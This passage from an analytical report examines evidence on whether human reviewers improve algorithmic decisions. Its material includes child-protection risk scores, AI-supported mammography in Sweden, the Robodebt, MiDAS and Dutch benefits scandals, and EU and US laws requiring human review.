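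In Colorado the score seems to have worked by directing attention to other facts, while in Northampton it changed what happened to the children it rated most at risk. The fall in later reports is less convincing than the fall in hospital visits. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a teacher or neighbour might have reported, so placing more children could reduce reports even if some of them had been safe at home. Separating a family is also a serious harm that a count of later reports doesn't measure.

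A 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, described in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), looked at workers who screened calls to a child welfare hotline, where a technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

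These workers did much better than the students in the flight simulator, who followed most of the false prompts. The workers had probably heard or read about the current allegation and could check the family's history, so they might have noticed when a score distorted by the fault didn't fit the file. There is no such sign when a tool works as designed but predicts the wrong thing. For example, someone could check every input to the health-cost algorithm that underrated black patients' needs and find no errors.

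Lee and colleagues also describe a study of call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by Cheng and co-authors. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the rates at which the county investigated black and white children. The screeners' decisions reduced it to 9 per cent, but the gap alone can't show whether they chose the right children to investigate.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

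Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's national screening programme. The MASAI trial of 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 compared this with a system in which an AI program first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also highlighted suspicious areas on the scans.

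If a tenth of women scored 10, the radiologists would make 110 readings for every 100 women instead of 200, or 45 per cent fewer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the actual reduction was 44 per cent and that the radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers. They did not raise more false alarms, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

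Finding more cancers may not help patients, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) therefore looked at interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. These include the dangerous cancers that screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI.

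The 12 per cent difference is about 82 women against 93, which could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that the new system was not worse by more than a small margin, and it did. AusDoc went further, reporting in its headline that the AI cuts interval cancers. It also reported 21 per cent fewer large tumours among the interval cancers, but that figure is based on even fewer women. The safest conclusion is that, with the AI, radiologists need to do only a little more than half the reading to avoid missing more of the cancers that matter, and may miss fewer.

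This is more than most experiments on augmentation show, because the comparison group had two experts per scan instead of one. But the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show synergy.

The division of work between the AI and the radiologists may matter as much as the quality of the AI. In the trial, a low score meant that one radiologist read the scan instead of two, so the AI never cleared a woman of cancer on its own. If it gave a low score to a scan with a visible tumour, a radiologist could still find it. Radiologists might read a scan less carefully after seeing a low score, but if this happened often, interval cancers should have increased, and they did not.

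### Hiring and college admissions

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied managers who received applicants' job test results but could override them. The managers who most often overrode the results ended up with worse employees. If they had done so because they had learned something useful about an applicant, their employees should have been at least as good as other managers'.

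Comparing managers can mislead if they face different applicants. The manager of an unpopular branch might hire people with low scores because everyone with a high score has taken a job elsewhere, and would then seem to be overriding the test.

Lee and colleagues ran their admissions experiment at a highly selective American university during the 2021–22 cycle. The university had stopped requiring standardised tests, applications had risen, and it wanted a score to help officers decide which files to read early. The researchers trained two models on slightly different sets of past applications. The models were about equally accurate overall, but more than 70 per cent of applicants fell in a different tenth of the ranking depending on which model scored them.

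For each of 19,545 applications, the officer saw a score from one of two equally good models, chosen at random. This let the researchers test the effect of a less favourable score without deliberately lowering anyone's score, which would have been unethical. Showing officers the more favourable score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores were far apart.

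An arbitrary choice made in building the model didn't determine who got in, which is reassuring for applicants and suggests that these officers didn't defer to the model. But we would expect the same result if the officers had ignored the score, and in that case the university got little from it except perhaps a better order for reading the files. The experiment can't show how having a score affected the officers' decisions, because every officer saw a score from one model or the other.

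The models predicted whether the university would admit someone, so they were models of the judge, like those Dawes studied. Nobody can say whether the models would choose better than the officers, because the university has no agreed measure of success. To avoid this question, Lee and colleagues tested only whether the decision changed with the score.

### What separated the successes from the failures

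Staff made better decisions with decision aids in the two child protection trials and in breast cancer screening, but not in the courts. The table compares what the staff knew and what the score was for in each setting.

| Setting | What staff knew beyond the score | Use of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Bail, Dane County | What came out at the hearing | Recommendation to the judge |
| Sentencing, Virginia | The facts of the case | Recommendation to the judge |
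| Bail, Kentucky | The facts of the case | Recommended default |
| Child protection, Colorado | The current allegation | Prompt for a team's discussion |
| Child protection, Northampton | The case records | Guide to which cases need scrutiny |
| Mammograms, Sweden | Their own reading of the scan | Number of radiologists per scan |
| College admissions | Essays, references and the university's priorities | One item in the file |

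The Colorado tool predicts better than the pretrial tools, but not by enough to explain why injury visits fell 29 per cent in Colorado while there was no effect in Dane County. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to someone who goes on to have the predicted outcome than to someone who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1. The Colorado tool scored 0.76. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which six pretrial tools, including the one in Dane County, scored from 0.64 to 0.73. An agency's own decisions about foster care may also be easier to predict than crime.

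A clearer difference is that the Colorado tool's designers excluded the current allegation. Workers always had the allegation in front of them, so it was obvious what they could add. A judge reading a bail score has already seen most of the facts behind it and has to guess what it missed. The bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues also had information the algorithm lacked, but most of them still did worse than it did, so private information wasn't enough by itself. The Colorado teams had to agree unanimously and write down the main points as they went, which may have kept out weak reasons.

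In Sweden and Northampton, the score helped direct experts' attention to the cases that needed it most. Using a score this way is easier than deciding whether to overrule it, because a wrong score wastes some effort or removes a safeguard but doesn't settle the case. Courts could use scores similarly, for example to choose which defendants get a longer hearing or a second judge, but none of the court studies tested this.

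There are too few trials to tell which of these differences mattered most. The decisions also differed in how much they could achieve. Early treatment can stop a cancer, and a visit from a social worker may protect a child, but if Griffin and colleagues are right, cash bail changes the behaviour of about one defendant in 20.

Trials of decision aids are also easier to run where outcomes are routinely recorded, as cancers and injuries are, than in sentencing or admissions. Even measurable outcomes can take a long time to arrive. Dane County decided to introduce its bail score in 2017, and the summary of the final results is dated January 2024.

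## Failures of automated decisions and laws requiring human review

In the Colorado and Swedish trials, researchers measured what a tool did on real cases. Governments in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands had no such evidence when they automated part of the search for people who had received too much public money, and they harmed tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Critics often cite these cases when they call for a person to review what a machine decides, but inquiries, audits and court records show that people took part in all three failures.

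### Australia's Robodebt

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office holds employers' figures, which may cover a whole year. For years the Department of Human Services used differences between the two sets of figures to choose about 20,000 files a year for checking. A compliance officer then contacted the recipient and, if necessary, got payment details from the employer.

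Robodebt removed most of that work, according to the overview of the royal commission's report reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). If a recipient did not explain the gap online, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights it covered. If the average was too high for the benefit paid, the system raised a debt.

Suppose a student earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. While she has no earnings, she correctly receives a benefit of 500 dollars a fortnight. Averaging her income over the year makes her appear to have earned 1,000 dollars in each of the 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100, she would appear entitled to 50 dollars a fortnight. The system would demand 450 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights she received the benefit, or 5,850 dollars, plus a 10 per cent penalty,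 although she owed nothing.

Averaging has no noise, because it treats identical records identically. But it has a large bias for people who claim benefits only between jobs, because it always assigns some of their earnings to weeks when they earned nothing.

The department relied on recipients to correct the figures. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent had made contact, and it deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Some recipients confirmed a correct annual total without being warned that the system would then average it. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

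Other officials could have stopped the scheme. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. Members of the appeals tribunal later set aside debts for that reason, but the department corrected those cases and kept using the method. In 2017 the national ombudsman, with a good deal of input from the department, reported that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available.

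The government stopped raising debts based on averages alone in November 2019. The royal commission says the scheme's unfairness had become apparent by early 2017, and figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) imply that about four-fifths of some 1.15 million reviews came after that. The commission also identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*.

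The government refunded 746 million Australian dollars to about 381,000 people and cancelled unpaid debts. It paid about 112 million more in 2022 under a class action settlement. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* describes a further 475 million in compensation, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026. The New Daily (2026) reports roughly 125,000 registered claimants, so an equal split would give each 3,800 dollars. Claimants who want an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, nearly 12 years after the full launch. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save 1.7 billion dollars over five years, but The New Daily puts the scheme's cost at more than 2.4 billion.

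### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used similar arithmetic from October 2013 to August 2015, but to find people guilty of fraud. Its MiDAS system compared benefit records with employers' quarterly wage reports. If an employer did not give weekly earnings, the system spread the quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. Someone who worked for six weeks and then lost the job would seem to have earned wages while on benefits.

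Fraud also requires intent, which wage records can't show. MiDAS therefore sent the claimant a questionnaire and treated a failure to answer within 10 or 14 days as proof of intentional deception. It also found intentional deception when claimants denied lying but chose "I needed the money" as their reason for believing they were entitled to benefits. The system reviewed claims going back six years, and many people had moved or no longer checked their online accounts.

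The penalty was four times any overpayment of $500 or more, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had received benefits in 2013 and didn't answer the questionnaire, faced a penalty of $28,380 on an alleged overpayment of $7,095. She said she was unaware of the questionnaire, but someone had checked her online account 22 times before the agency found her guilty, which makes it hard to establish what she knew.

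Staff took part in many of the decisions. The agency estimated that only about 14.8 per cent of the fraud findings might have been fully automatic. But employees used the same decision trees as the computer, so failing to respond was treated as fraud whether an employee or the computer handled the case.

A consulting firm had advised the agency to have examiners review the system's recommendations, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree, which would have made agreeing easier. The firm also wanted to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the consequences too harsh, the sort of reluctance that Solove and Matsumi value.

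Estimates of the harm vary. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gave an early count, and Bridge Michigan later put the number at 40,000. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a review had found errors in 93 per cent of cases decided by the computer. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reversed 47.5 per cent of the cases it had reviewed that year, from a group of about 28,000.

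These percentages cover different cases, so neither is an error rate for the whole system. The reviewers also overturned every finding based only on an unanswered questionnaire, so a reversal means the state hadn't proved fraud, but the claimant may still have been overpaid. One plaintiff admitted misreporting her wages but said it was a mistake.

The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and the US Department of Labor concluded that November that its practices had violated federal law. In a 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to review the findings. Bridge Michigan reports another settlement, for $20 million, in 2022. Michigan also banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

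### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes an algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used to help choose whom to investigate. It scored applications for childcare benefit by their risk of inaccuracy. Officials reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand, but according to Amnesty they didn't learn why an application had scored high, so it was difficult for them to tell a good reason for suspicion from a bad one. One bad reason was dual nationality, which the authority treated as grounds for suspicion, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020).

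What happened to the family then depended on the law and on officials' decisions. From 2012, the authority regarded parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their share of childcare costs, and it stopped their allowance without giving reasons. Tens of thousands of parents faced false accusations of fraud and demands for thousands of euros, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Some lost their jobs, homes or marriages. The government resigned in January 2021, having already promised at least 30,000 euros to each affected family, according to Dutch News' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021).

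*Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, blamed all three branches of government. Its English summary describes badly drafted laws, some left uncorrected for almost two decades, that erased the distinction between a mistake and deliberate fraud. Money recovered from parents gave officials an incentive to look for more fraud, even where there was none. The administrative courts, which were supposed to be the final human check, knew how devastating the policy was but failed to protect people. The inquiry found that unsubstantiated risk scores had worsened the harm but did not treat them as the main cause.

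### The algorithm, the policy or the missing review

If the Dutch authority had chosen families at random, the same harsh rules would still have ruined people who made small mistakes, though probably fewer of them would have had a second nationality. So the rules caused most of the harm, and the algorithm affected who suffered it.

In Australia and Michigan, the programs applied faulty rules that officials had chosen as policy. Australian officials treated average income as proof of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, while Michigan officials treated a failure to respond as proof of intent to defraud. A more accurate estimate of fortnightly income would have reduced the number of false debts in Australia, but it would not have given the government the legal power to demand money based on an estimate.

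In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, a lawyer said the royal commission's main message was that there "should have been a human in the loop". The officers who used to contact employers would probably have caught many of the false debts. But in a manual version the department ran in 2015, staff still relied on the tax data if a recipient did not respond. In Michigan, a lawyer for the claimants told Metro Times that many of the abusive standards continued after employees took over the decisions. He was arguing his clients' case, but his claim is plausible because the court described staff using the same decision trees. Officers' duty to look for evidence had protected Australians, and an agency can remove that duty even if it keeps the officers.

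The algorithms themselves did add scale. Australia went from about 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week. Officers had previously chosen the files most likely to show an overpayment. Automation made it easy to pursue the weaker cases too, and shifted the work of disproving them to recipients, some of whom no longer had payslips from five years earlier.

### The missing comparison

These scandals came to light because something had gone badly wrong, so they can't show how often automated systems fail. They also don't show how often human systems fail, so they can't be used to compare the two.

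Automated errors may also be easier to expose than human ones. If 1,000 caseworkers each wrongly accused 40 people over several years, for many different reasons, they would make 40,000 false accusations, as many as Bridge Michigan attributes to MiDAS. But there would be no single rule for a journalist to publish or a judge to strike down. Even in Michigan, the federal court refused to let the claimants sue as a class, partly because their experiences differed so much.

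A fair comparison would need random samples of decisions from before and after each system was introduced, checked to the same standard. Michigan reviewed findings from October 2013 to August 2015, while MiDAS's automatic function was on. Reviewing a similar sample from 2012 might have shown whether MiDAS was worse than the process it replaced or had inherited some of that process's faults.

The failures are still strong evidence against a careless version of the Awful Human Argument, in which speed and consistency are enough to justify automation. We can learn little from them about algorithms that researchers have tested against real outcomes. The Australian department, for example, launched its online system nationally without properly evaluating the pilot.

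### Laws that require a person

The best-known law requiring human review is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person explicitly consents to, or that another law authorises with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

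The word "solely" could let an organisation avoid the rule by adding an employee who approves everything. European data protection regulators have therefore issued guidance saying that the employee's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that they must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in the law. A bank had refused a woman a loan after getting her credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and the bank made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the woman might have no effective way to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the bank might not have the information.

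The ruling's test depends on how much influence a score has, not just on whose name is on the letter. This is a better test, but harder to apply. If a bank refuses 95 per cent of applicants with low scores, that rate alone doesn't show whether the bank followed the scores blindly or its staff looked at each file and usually agreed.

The EU's AI Act instead regulates the design of the system. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used for hiring, credit and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary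 competence, training and authority.

Awareness is a weak remedy, judging by the experiments in which warnings and general instructions to verify did little to help people spot errors. An amendment has also postponed the requirement, along with the other high-risk duties, until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review.

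Robodebt and MiDAS might not count as AI under the Act, because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The Michigan court described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". A law aimed at sophisticated models could therefore leave out two of the best-documented failures, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR would apply to an automated decision no matter how simple its formula.

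Michigan bans fraud findings made by computer alone, and a California law of September 2026 bans firing decisions made by AI alone. The value of such laws depends on what the human reviewer has to do. A manager who must speak to the employee and check the records may catch a mistake, but one who approves 40 dismissals in an afternoon probably won't.

### Proving that review works

Ben Green, who ran the experiment on bail and loan decisions with Yiling Chen, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made without a person, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require the person's involvement to be meaningful. Green objects that all of them depend on people overseeing algorithms, which the evidence suggests they usually do badly. He adds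 that the policies can make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews it, and then blame the official when something goes wrong.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed form of human review works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the agency's case. For a bail score, this might mean running a trial like Dane County's before a state adopted the tool.

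This would have obstructed Robodebt, since the department had no proper evaluation to submit. But the cabinet proposal for the scheme falsely stated that how officials assessed income would not change. An agency willing to mislead the cabinet might also mislead a review panel, so the panel would need access to the rules and data. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine, and consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions.

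Green's proposal favours the existing arrangement when the evidence is inconclusive, as does Wang and colleagues' demand that developers justify predictive systems. Coglianese and Lai would treat human and digital procedures equally, and they list human weaknesses such as fatigue, bias and groupthink alongside those of machines. Their preconditions for machine learning include a clearly defined goal and enough data that resembles the cases the system will handle.

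MiDAS would have failed the first of these conditions, because nothing in its data recorded intent. For bail, the two proposals could lead to different decisions. Suppose a trial finds that a score reduces missed court dates by 5 per cent, with a margin of error from a 15 per cent fall to a 5 per cent rise. Coglianese and Lai's approach would allow a court to adopt the score because it probably helps, if it was no worse in other respects. Green's would probably require the court to wait for stronger evidence. Waiting makes more sense if a mistake would be hard to reverse, as when a state builds a fraud system around a rule and then has to refund thousands of people.

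Aziz Huq goes further than either in doubting the value of a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he finds no justification for a general right to one in accuracy, participation, reason-giving or effects on other people. He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that courts could enforce. He thinks this would usually be the best protection against unfair procedures, discrimination and invasions of privacy, but he would not use machines for questions the technology isn't suited to.

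A recipient with such a right could have challenged Robodebt by comparing its averages with a sample of real payslips. But a person with one debt notice can't show that a system is badly calibrated, because calibration can only be measured across many cases. The right would be useful only if claimants could obtain the data and bring cases together, or if a regulator did so for them. It also requires an outcome to check the decisions against, which sentencing and university admissions lack.

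In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price criticise the assumption that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both, which is the legal version of the Better Together Argument. They accept that there may be good reasons to include a person, but want lawmakers to say what they are. They distinguish nine roles the person might have: correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, taking responsibility, slowing the process down, helping others to use the system, preserving a job, or serving only as a sign that someone has done something about the problem.

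These roles require different things. An official who corrects errors needs independent evidence and enough time to use it. An official who explains decisions needs to know how the system reached them, which the Dutch reviewers did not. If the only purpose is to slow down dismissals, a compulsory week's delay might work as well as a reviewer. If a law requires only "human oversight", an agency cannot know which of these to provide, and a court cannot tell whether the agency has provided it.

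### Accountability, appeal and being heard

Several of these roles, including accountability, could justify keeping a person even if the machine is more accurate. After MiDAS failed, the software company said the agency had controlled the rules, and the consultants said they had only given advice. Naming an official who must answer for a system makes it harder for everyone involved to pass on the blame. But the official must be able to change or stop the system. Otherwise, ministers could choose a rule and leave a junior caseworker to take the blame for it.

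People also need a way to appeal, and they can't use it well unless they know what to dispute. Australian debt notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt. MiDAS sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, and many people learned of the accusation after the 30-day appeal period had ended. An explanation and an official they could reach would have helped people even if most of the debts had been correct.

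Being heard also matters for its own sake. Someone accused of fraud may want to tell their side to a person who can understand it, even if doing so doesn't change the result. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that a hearing made machine judges seem fairer, which suggests that many people feel this way. The Dutch inquiry recommended giving citizens a right to personal contact with the government.

None of these reasons requires a person to check every decision in advance. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions a year, of which 500 are wrong. Spending ten minutes reviewing every decision would take 1,667 hours. In about the same time, staff could hold two-hour hearings for 800 people who appealed, long enough to examine payslips or call an employer. But only 40 per cent of people in the Robodebt pilots made contact. If the same share of people with wrong decisions appealed, 300 errors would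 remain even if the hearings corrected the other 200.

Those 300 people would probably include many who were ill, had moved house or struggled with official letters. An appeal system can't protect them unless the office also changes what happens when nobody replies. In both Robodebt and MiDAS, failing to reply led to a debt. An agency could instead telephone the person, ask the employer for weekly figures, or drop the case if the sum was small.
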